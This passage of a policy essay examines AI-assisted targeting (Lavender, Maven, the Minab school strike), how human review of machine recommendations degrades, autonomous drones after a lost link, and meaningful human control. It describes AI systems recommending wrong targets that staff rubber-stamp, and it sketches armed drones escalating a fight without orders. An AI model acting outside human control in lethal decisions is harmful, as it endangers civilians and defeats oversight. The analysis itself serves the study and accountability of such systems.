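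*As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes a case in which human review caught an error. An intelligence officer told the reporters that the system had treated a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" as evidence against several Palestinians whose profiles contained it. The spreadsheet was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 school students. The officer discovered this by opening the file, and would have missed it by checking only whether the target was a man. The army told the reporters that AI made its intelligence work more accurate.

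### How many wrong targets get through

The number of wrong targets that survive a review is easy to calculate:

wrong targets approved = targets on the list × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose that software produces a list of 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. If each review takes 20 seconds and reviewers catch half the errors, then

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 wrong targets approved

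The error rate and the 20 seconds come from the officers' account of Lavender. The other figures are invented, including how many more errors reviewers catch when they have more time. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct target.

| Time per target | Errors caught (assumed) | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong | Time for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
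| 20 seconds | 50% | 50 | 5.3% | 33 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 70% | 30 | 3.2% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 85% | 15 | 1.6% | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 100 hours |

Under these assumptions, lengthening each review from 20 seconds to ten minutes removes 35 wrong targets but takes 30 times as long. An army that bought the software to get through targets quickly will be reluctant to accept the delay. At 20 seconds per name, one person would need about 206 hours to review all 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked.

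A reviewer with 20 seconds per target would probably catch fewer than half the errors. If the reviewer checks only that the target is a man, repeating the check won't reveal that he was wrongly listed as a militant. More time wouldn't help much either if the reviewer sees only the data the software used. If 40 of the 100 wrong targets rest on out-of-date records that look normal on the screen, at least 40 will be approved however long the reviewer takes, unless someone looks for newer information elsewhere.

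Adding a second reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors would cut the 50 wrong approvals to 25, but only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, which is less likely when both read the same file with the same recommendation at the top. The size of the list matters too. If a program got only 5 per cent of targets wrong but let the same staff approve a list of 5,000, there would be 125 wrong approvals if they still caught half of the errors.

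An army could measure how often its targeting staff catch false targets instead of guessing. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray screening to test whether screeners notice them, and an army could do the same with known false targets. The results would also give a commander a strong reason to slow down.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, at first to detect objects in drone footage. Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its role, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an early strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the men inside were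 farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Maven only detected the vehicle and a person decided that it was a threat, but that person would probably not have faced the decision without the detection.

Today's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and intelligence reports in one program. It can suggest targets and help staff rank them, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran in 2026, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary that cites Reuters. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also used Anthropic's language model Claude through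 Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he didn't name the tools. IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he said again in April that humans were always in the loop.

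The strike that has most tested this assurance came on 28 February, the first day of the war, when missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, which show that a wall was built between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016.

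Accounts of the software's role in this have changed. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the base would have been on a list that analysts had built over decades, and reviewers should have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. With only outdated information, the reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military site. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

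Later reports give Maven a larger role. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these claims and notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

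The two accounts are compatible. People had supplied the wrong label, and the software passed it on as a recommendation, which may have made an old mistake look like a new finding. Sources also told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, staff trusted a computer-generated recommendation but ignored computer-generated warnings. Automation bias explains only the trust in the recommendation, while pressure to be ready on the first day of a war would explain both.

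Officials have not confirmed any of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command refused to discuss whether AI had a role. By late September the military had still not formally accepted responsibility for the strike, though Cooper had testified that it "correlated" with a US attack. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes. This denial does not exclude software that recommends targets without selecting them in the Pentagon's sense. Central Command received the findings of the military's own investigation in April, but they were still unpublished in late October.

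On Sharkey's scale, each system's place depends on whose account is right:

| System | On the armed forces' account | On the unnamed sources' account |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Level 2 or 3, with an analyst's own identification | Level 3 |
| Lavender | Level 1, with a database that analysts consult | Level 3, without the time to deliberate that Sharkey required |
| Maven in Iran | Level 1 or 2 | Level 2 in form, but level 3 for staff who accepted what it recommended |

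No account puts any of them at level 4 or 5. Minab is the more troubling case for Sharkey's scale, because a fixed target on a list allowed far more than 20 seconds for review. An officer could have spent an hour on the deliberation that level 1 requires and approved the target anyway if the file still listed it as a naval facility.

### The case for using the software

Defenders of these systems point first to the information that the old method missed. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had often left a lot of information "on the floor" because there were too few analysts to process it. He favours using AI in target selection for that reason. Arkin made a similar argument in 2014 about machines' ability to combine sources. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, an official told Croxton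 (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. An analyst who has to search eight programs for evidence of a school is more likely to miss it than one who searches a single program.

The Minab strike partly supports this argument. There was public evidence of the school, and software could have found it faster than a person. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. They also added more public information. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so the next user may start from the same wrong label.

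These changes use software to look for reasons against a strike, which is a better use of it than drawing up longer lists of targets. A false alarm from such a check wastes some of an analyst's time, which is less serious than the deaths a false target can cause. Ideally, a separate program would do the checking, so that the check is independent of the recommendations.

The other part of the defence is that officers keep the final authority. This is true of every system described here, and it has some value, because an officer who doubts a target can refuse it. But Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Even Jack Shanahan, a retired officer and Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that there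 was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Software that does hours of work in seconds could give reviewers hours more to check each target. But commanders decide whether reviewers get that time, and Cooper defended the tools by saying that they help leaders decide faster than the enemy can react.

Cuts to human review make this worse. In 2022 the Pentagon introduced a programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. They might have found the school whether or not Maven had recommended the site.

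Nobody outside the armed forces can say whether the software has saved civilians overall. Shabibi examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that it had made strikes safer. The investigation can't show that Maven caused the increase, because the US government keeps secret which strikes used it. The government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year it introduced Maven there. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have rare but notorious accidents and fewer deaths overall. Researchers can compare crashes per mile for cars, but armies publish no similar data for targets.

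### Blame on the person who approves

When a strike goes wrong, others can also blame the human in the loop. The American researcher Madeleine Elish called this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, an operator with little real control over an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the people who designed it.

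According to a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, such operators may be guilty of insubordination if they take too long to approve an attack, and may break the laws of war if they don't think hard enough. The post suggests that the real victims of killer robots may be soldiers who become responsible for actions that are not their own. The people killed are more obviously victims, but it is still unfair to hold an officer responsible for a rushed approval when the officer did not choose the limit of 20 seconds per name.

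The defence of honest mistake gives such officers some protection, but it may also cover people who deserve it less. Each person in the process can truthfully say that they relied on someone else: the approving officer on the recommendation, the software's makers on the military's records, and the analysts who kept the records on superiors who gave the site a low priority. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a US official said that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Human Rights Watch (2026) denies that this makes the strike a "blameless mistake". It argues that the military as a whole had a duty to take all feasible precautions, and that checking whether a building was still a naval facility was clearly feasible.

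David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. Even if he is right, that does little to establish who was at fault. A fairer inquiry would examine what each person could have done to prevent the strike. The officer who approved the target should answer for ignoring a warning on the screen, if there was one. Whoever set the number of targets the staff had to approve by the first morning should answer for how much time they had, and whoever removed the civilian-harm specialists should answer for their absence.

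Logs like those Heyns expected autonomous weapons to keep would help investigators divide blame in this way. Maven could record how long each reviewer spent on a target, which evidence they opened and how often they rejected one. If the log showed that an officer approved hundreds of targets in 20 seconds each and never rejected one, investigators would have good reason to question the commander who accepted that as a review.

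## Speed, lost communications and the risk of an arms race

An officer can check a target only if there is time and the officer is still in contact with the weapon. Paul Scharre told the May 2014 meeting that speed and lost communications were the two main reasons for armed forces to take the human out of the loop. According to Wareham, he added that 23 countries were developing armed drones and that programmers were already writing code to deal with both problems.

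Participants in the ICRC's March meeting mentioned other motives for armed forces to use autonomous weapons, namely lower costs, fewer personnel and less danger to their own soldiers. Remotely controlled weapons can provide much of that. But remote control is no help if the radio link is dead or the operator reacts too slowly, so Scharre's two reasons are harder for critics to answer.

### What an aircraft should do without its link

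Scharre asked the delegates what an unmanned vehicle should do when it loses contact. It could return home, strike fixed targets or switch to surveillance. He also asked whether it could fight to defend itself. Two years later, according to The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, it was still unclear whether Taranis, Britain's experimental combat drone, would circle, go home or do something else if its satellite link failed, or how it would respond to an attack.

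Suppose an unmanned aircraft is 300 kilometres inside enemy territory. Its operators have approved an attack on a bridge. Jamming cuts the link while they are using the aircraft's cameras to look for mobile missile launchers.

If the aircraft goes home, it kills nobody, but the enemy has saved the bridge with a jammer that may cost far less than the aircraft. An enemy who knew that every drone would do this could turn back a whole fleet. Returning can also go wrong. In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, over Maryland. Operators had programmed it to return to its launch point if this happened, but it flew towards Washington, according to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*. The military readied F-16 fighters to intercept it before the Navy regained control about half an hour later.

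The aircraft could instead bomb the bridge. Since a person has chosen that target, this requires no more autonomy than a cruise missile has. As with the mobile headquarters, the danger is that refugees may have started across the bridge since the operators last saw it, and nobody can call off the attack. The operators could reduce this danger by making their approval expire after, say, 20 minutes without contact.

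Surveillance is safer for civilians, but the aircraft can't send its pictures until it regains the link or lands. By then the launchers may have moved. The enemy also has longer to shoot the aircraft down.

Self-defence covers several very different actions. Releasing flares or turning away endangers few people, and shooting down an incoming missile is much like what Phalanx does. Destroying the battery that fired the missile would kill its crew, and near a tense border those could be the first deaths of a war. Killing to protect an aircraft with nobody aboard is also harder to justify than killing to protect a pilot, because the army would lose only equipment.

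Scharre's list, as Wareham records it, leaves out the choice critics feared most: continuing to search for launchers and attacking any that the software finds. Only this and firing back at the battery would require the software to select people or crewed equipment to attack. A lost link therefore justifies less autonomy than it first seems to, but holding back is also risky, since a launcher that escapes may soon fire on a city. One speaker at the ICRC's meeting thought an unsupervised weapon might be valuable when a mission was critical and the enemy had jammed communications, provided the user was confident that it would do better than humans in the same situation, which no army in 2014 had a standard way of testing.

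The US delegation described a more cautious approach in May. It said its policy provided for an "abort kill switch" that would let a weapon destroy itself or hold its fire in unexpected conditions. This only works if the weapon can detect that conditions are unexpected, which is easy when it loses contact but not when there are refugees on a bridge.

### Seconds to stop a missile

An incoming missile can make human approval impossible even when every radio works. Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 27 kilometres away, and the crew must launch an interceptor before the missile comes within 9 kilometres. They have as long as the missile takes to cover the 18 kilometres in between:

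time to decide = 18,000 metres ÷ speed of the missile

If an officer needs ten seconds to examine each missile and approve a shot, the results are:

| Speed of the missiles | Time to decide | Shots one officer can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 60 seconds | 6 |
| 900 metres per second | 20 seconds | 2 |

The figures are invented, but the speeds are realistic for anti-ship missiles. One officer could handle a single missile of either kind, but not eight arriving together. If an interceptor misses, a gun that opens fire at 1,800 metres has six seconds to stop the slower missile and two to stop the faster one.

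Insisting on approval for every shot could therefore lead to the loss of the ship and its crew. Letting an officer veto shots keeps a person involved, but a participant in the March meeting doubted that such supervision meant much if the time to intervene was extremely short. The remaining option is for the captain to turn on an automatic mode when an attack seems likely and turn it off when friendly aircraft approach. The captain then decides minutes or hours earlier, and about the whole situation rather than each shot. This occasionally leads to disaster when the captain or the machine misjudges the situation, as in the Patriot accidents of 2003. Many governments have accepted that risk. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this kind.

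Some officers wanted to go a little further. Leading Edge Airpower's *Response to the Open Letter Calling for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2016) proposed an "autonomous shooting mode" to protect friendly forces, with a black box to record every decision to shoot. The paper would limit autonomous weapons to intense combat in which a commander facing a saturation attack could not keep total control, and it considered the sea, the air and the desert more suitable for them than other places.

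This is a strong argument for automatic defences, but it doesn't extend easily to weapons that search for targets, because an attacker looking for a radar or a column of tanks usually has more than a few seconds. The Czech delegation made this distinction in May, saying it could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions with no human in the loop but not on defence against aircraft.

Switzerland asked whether autonomy was the only answer to faster operations. Often there are others, such as detecting threats earlier. If an aircraft's radar had spotted the faster missiles 99 kilometres from the ship, the officer would have had 100 seconds instead of 20, enough time to approve ten shots.

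The hardest case is a fight between machines. A remotely piloted fighter might lose to one whose software reacts at once, so the side flying it would want to automate too. It would need the speed because its enemy had automated, and each side's improvements would give the other a reason to follow.

### Officers who had doubts

Several speakers with military experience showed limited enthusiasm for autonomous weapons, despite the argument from speed. Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot of the French armed forces called the weapons a "vital subject" but said nobody was planning to deploy them. He expected them to be expensive to buy and maintain, and thought armies were "very unlikely" to use them in populated areas, where troops need contact with local people to win their support.

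That last point applies to a war against insurgents, in which the army wants the population on its side, but it would not restrain an army trying to frighten a city into surrender. The prediction about cost was reasonable for the sophisticated aircraft that many people had in mind, but it depended on autonomous weapons being expensive.

Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, expected control to stay with the commander in charge, through the ordinary chain of command. He accepted that autonomous weapons were "part of a revolution in military affairs" but said that they "don't generate new capability". A speaker at the ICRC's meeting similarly expected supervised weapons to be more useful, because armed forces need systematic control over the use of force. Richter's argument is weaker under heavy jamming. Commanders dislike weapons that they can't direct, but they may then have to choose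 between a weapon outside their control and one that doesn't reach its target.

Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy was the most worried of the three. He told the May meeting that warfare had moved from a human realm to one combining humans and machines, and now faced a machine realm. In that realm, *swarms* (large groups of machines that coordinate with one another) could attack people without human control or empathy. Boulanin and Grip record that he also warned about cyberattacks and the difficulty of making the weapons work with allied forces.

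Hagerott thought autonomous weapons could bring short-term benefits while degrading human control over the long term. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, expected a similar change. In a passage reproduced in Payne (2014), *Stopping killer robots*, they wrote that humans would gradually shift "from full command, to partial command, to oversight and so on". A gradual change is dangerous because each step can look sensible. A navy might automate its guns, then the choice of interceptor, then the decision to switch on the automatic mode. After 20 years it might have no officers who could do the work themselves.

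To prevent this, Hagerott proposed limits on physical machines. States would restrict the number of machines, restrict devices smaller than a human, and ban machines from impersonating people. Inspectors can count and measure machines, but they can't see the software that makes a weapon autonomous from outside, and its owner can change it overnight. The limits on number and size also directly address swarms, since a thousand small drones pose dangers that ten large ones don't.

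But small machines are also the easiest to hide and the cheapest to build. A limit would have to either include remotely controlled drones of the same size, which many armies want, or distinguish them from autonomous ones by their software, which is the difficulty Hagerott was trying to avoid.

### From an arms race to an accidental war

Other critics worried more about several armies acquiring the weapons at once than about any one army losing control. Gubrud (2014) argued in *Stopping killer robots* that autonomous weapons could be militarily potent and were a great threat for that reason. He thought supporters of the weapons were repeating claims that had driven the Cold War. Pakistan told the May meeting that the weapons would be "highly destabilizing" and warned of an "unchecked robotic arms race". It added that countries might respond to autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons or other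 weapons of mass destruction.

Gubrud (2013), in *Stopping Killer Robots*, blamed America's growing use of drones since 2001 for their rapid spread around the world. Autonomy could spread even faster because, as a speaker in March pointed out, civilian companies drive its development and their work is fairly easy to adapt for weapons. Even the US delegation, which opposed a ban, remarked that an unethical person might one day arm a robot vacuum cleaner in a garage. Austria and Germany were concerned that terrorists would obtain autonomous weapons.

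Critics also worried about how opposing systems would interact, which Noel Sharkey had called unpredictable. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones, each programmed to fire back if attacked. One drone mistakes a flare from a fishing boat for a missile launch and shoots at the nearest enemy drone. The enemy drones return fire within a second, and dozens of machines are fighting before either country's duty officer knows what happened. Apart from the first drone's mistake, all the software has worked as intended. The designers couldn't have tested how the two systems would interact, because each country keeps its software secret.

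One of Gubrud's proposals from 2015 would help here by allowing human-supervised automated defences against incoming munitions but forbidding them to return fire autonomously. The first drone in the strait could then have shot only at the flare.

Austria, Germany and Japan shared ICRAC's fear that autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to use force. India thought the few states with a military advantage would be more inclined to use force, and that expecting them not to use the weapons was illogical.

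Finally, fast weapons could make a crisis more dangerous. A later analysis from ICRAC defines *crisis instability* as a situation with significant incentives to attack quickly. If a government believes that the enemy's first strike would destroy its drones within minutes, it has a reason to launch them first. The enemy can work this out and has the same reason to attack first. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, used the lessons of the Cold War to develop this argument, which they noted had received little systematic attention compared with the law and ethics of the weapons.

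### Two replies

Nils Melzer answered that autonomous weapons could lower the attacker's risk, but so could any other means of warfare. He argued that they would not escalate conflicts, since all states must resolve disputes peacefully. He also thought governments were unlikely to delegate a political decision as delicate as whether to use force.

The comparison with other weapons is a good reply to the argument about readiness to use force. Remotely piloted drones already let a government attack without risking a pilot's life, so removing the operator as well probably makes little political difference. The comparison works less well for the example of the strait, because two autonomous drones could start a battle while both sides' operators are asleep, which remotely piloted drones can't do. Melzer's point about delegation doesn't cover this case either, because neither government decided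 to use force. A legal duty to settle disputes peacefully is also a poor guide to what states will do, as Russia showed when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite having that duty.

The other common reply was that nobody could stop the development of these weapons. *Killer Robots: Regulate, don't ban* (2014), an Oxford policy memo published just before the November meeting, said they had already arrived and would become widespread within years rather than decades. Jody Williams had rejected this argument in May, saying that robots might be inevitable but that giving them decisions about life and death was not.

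Williams is right that these are separate claims, and armies have rejected such weapons before. Gubrud gives the example of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small American cruise missile designed to circle over a battlefield looking for tanks, missile launchers or personnel. The US military cancelled it in 2005 amid concerns about its reliability, controllability and legality. But such restraint can be temporary, since spending on weapons that find their own targets later increased. After the CCW's third expert meeting in 2016, Gubrud wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that the arms race had taken off.

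The more serious version of the reply is that an army without these weapons would lose to an army with them. Whether it would depends on how much autonomy improves a weapon in battle, and the war in Ukraine has provided the first large body of evidence on this.

### Jamming and autonomous drones in Ukraine

Pilots on both sides fly small attack drones by radio, watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often breaks the link during the final approach. Developers therefore added software that can follow a target by its appearance. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and if the link fails, the drone continues towards the vehicle by itself.

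Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The estimate does not come from a controlled test, and crews may save the better drones for easier targets. But an army at war would find it hard to refuse even half that improvement.

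By 2026 the technique was common enough that the Norwegian journalist Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, described it as the usual arrangement. People flew the drones by hand until they were near the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. In August an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukraine increasingly used drones that could complete an attack after losing contact with their operator.

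In these attacks a person still selects the target, so the drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense at issue in Geneva. They resemble the aircraft that bombs its approved bridge, but the time between the pilot's last look and the strike is seconds rather than minutes or hours. The pilot may lose the chance to call off the attack, but the situation has little time to change.

Other drones fly without a link to an operator. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, that had hit a Ukrainian facility. It carried a camera and a computer but not the usual control antenna, according to *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026). Beskrestnov predicted that navigation, target-finding and attack would all become fully autonomous.

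Russia's larger Shahed drones have changed too. According to Beskrestnov, cited in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, two jamming "domes" over Kyiv block Shaheds that depend on satellite navigation or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city. Jamming could stop drones without shooting at them, and each side's success with it gave the other a reason to build drones that didn't need a link.

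It is less clear whether these Russian drones select their own targets. A drone without an antenna may compare the ground with stored pictures and fly to a building that an officer chose before launch, much like a cruise missile. Or its software may select the target, by searching an area for anything that looks like a vehicle and attacking it. Wreckage with a camera and a computer is consistent with both. Reports from the war call both kinds "autonomous", so a count of autonomous drones would not show how often machines select targets.

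Observers also disagree about where this is heading. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, expects the war to hasten weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Valle suggests that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily, a view close to Richter's in 2014. Armies can also respond to jamming without turning to autonomy. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed by radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps a human in control until the end of the flight.

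Of the predictions made in 2014, the one about proliferation has held up best. Madiot expected high costs, which proved wrong at least for small drones, because developers could add cheap cameras and computers to aircraft that armies already bought in large numbers. When he expressed doubts about populated areas, he did not anticipate the attacks on Kyiv. Sharkey's warning that enemies would try to fool the machines also looks sound. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), whose title means "It is no longer possible to stop the development", discusses dummy targets as a defence against AI guidance.

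The predictions about escalation remain largely untested. There is no well-documented case of opposing autonomous weapons starting a battle that nobody had ordered. Ukraine is a poor test because the fear concerned countries at peace or in a crisis, and an extra exchange of fire would hardly stand out between armies that are already fighting. The war is also not evidence that autonomy makes governments readier to attack, since Russia invaded with a large army of soldiers and developed most of these drones later.

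### The planned American command

The United States is now reorganising its forces around such weapons. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a single manager be created for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at a Marine Corps base in Virginia, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

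The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them to all the US armed forces. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in October, in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, that each service will also set up its own component command. The Pentagon plans to set up the main command in late 2027, according to Trevithick's *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (2026). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the memo was issued two months after Hegseth's announcement and sets near-term deadlines for the work.

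"Autonomous" in the command's name covers a wide range of machines, including drones that people fly remotely, so the plans don't show how many of its weapons will select their own targets. But the plans make Hagerott's limits on numbers and size harder to achieve, because a country that has built a command to supply cheap drones to every service would have to give up much of the command's purpose to accept a low limit on how many it may own.

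## Meaningful human control as a standard

Article 36, a British group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a critique of British policy. The group wanted to regulate what people must know and do when they use an autonomous weapon, whereas limits on the number and size of robots would regulate the machines themselves.

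### Two premises and three elements

The phrase rests on two premises, which Article 36 set out most clearly in 2016:

1. People broadly agree that a machine must not apply force without any human control at all.
2. Someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantial sense.

It follows that humans must have some control and that it must amount to something. "Meaningful" marks that threshold without fixing where it lies.

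The first premise excludes very little. Article 36 (2014) doubted that any state would defend a machine that moved about freely and killed people without reporting back. Somebody always sets a few of a weapon's parameters, so an army could satisfy this premise with almost no deliberate effort. The second premise is more demanding and applies equally to software that proposes targets for an officer to approve in 20 seconds.

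In 2013 the group listed three requirements, which it did not consider exhaustive:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, why a specific object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there immediately and later.
- *Action.* A human must do something positive to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

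An officer who launches a Harpy meets the action requirement, and a state could meet the accountability requirement by naming a responsible officer. The information requirement is harder to meet, because if the weapon finds its target hours after launch, nobody can have considered beforehand why it picked that specific object.

Article 36 also had a reason for requiring human control that didn't depend on how well machines perform. The British defence ministry had described proportionality and distinction as problems that would be difficult for a machine to "solve". The group replied that these rules don't have solutions. It argued that they work because people debate them and choose to comply when they could do otherwise, and a machine makes no such choice. This is a serious point about where the law gets its authority, but it does little to help civilians when a human attacker is careless.

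### What counts as one attack

The full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and what it requires depends heavily on what counts as an individual attack. Article 36 chose the attack as its unit because the rules on proportionality and precautions use the same unit. But Additional Protocol I defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary and does not limit their size.

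Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several strikes on several objects, provided that it has some boundary in space, time or purpose. Bombing ten tanks in one valley over five minutes is plausibly a single attack because a commander can view and judge the whole valley, but hunting tanks across a province for a week is not, because no commander could judge a whole province in that way. Under the group's reading of the law, a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

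Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack". If commanders could treat a whole offensive as one attack, they might find its total harm acceptable even though it included many strikes that were unlawful in themselves. The group therefore wanted the legal judgement made at the tactical level, about particular events in a particular place.

Sensor-fused weapons show why area and time matter. These are artillery shells and bombs, such as the German SMArt 155, that search a small area for something like the heat of an engine and fire at the first match. The gunner positions the search area and has no control afterwards. Article 36 noted that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match too. But the search is brief, so the gunner's knowledge of the area is still fairly fresh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 vehicles an hour use a road:

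vehicles that arrive after launch = vehicles per hour × hours of searching

On a road where one new vehicle arrives every minute, a shell that searches for 30 seconds will encounter an average of 0.5 vehicles that weren't there when the gunner fired. A munition that circles for six hours will encounter an average of 360, or 3,600 if its search area includes ten such roads. Better software makes a mistake about each vehicle less likely, but it gives the commander no information about them.

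No single limit on the area or duration of an attack would suit every setting. Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land. It has never proposed a figure in kilometres or minutes, and in 2014 it told governments only that the boundaries of an attack should be an important part of their discussions. The lack of a specific limit is the weakest point in the standard, because an army could call a six-hour hunt for targets a single attack in order to meet it.

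### The American and British wording

The American standard, set out in a 2012 directive, is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The standard refers to judgement rather than control because an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever it recommends. Automation can also improve judgement by freeing the operator from basic tasks to think about the wider situation.

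The American government and the campaigners agree that a person who merely presses a button does not exercise adequate control, but they differ over whether a human must judge each attack. The United States describes its directive as a deliberate decision to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions", and considers it impractical to set international standards that new technology may soon make obsolete.

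The directive does set a time limit. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period consistent with what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Even an attack on an approved target can count as "unintended" if circumstances have changed significantly, for example because the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire. The time limit addresses the same danger as Article 36's limits, but it lets the commander decide how long the period should be.

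Britain made the simplest of the three pledges. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". He had also said that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets "without involving a human in the command decision-making process". Article 36 welcomed this and pointed to the defence ministry's own doctrine of 2011. The doctrine describes an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It says that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

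The pledge and the doctrine are compatible if setting a weapon's parameters counts as control, as with Brimstone. A minister came close to saying this in a June 2013 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). He said that some defensive systems could operate automatically, but that there was "always a person involved in setting the parameters". Article 36 had already written that setting certain parameters was clearly not enough.

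### A ship's gun and a searching munition

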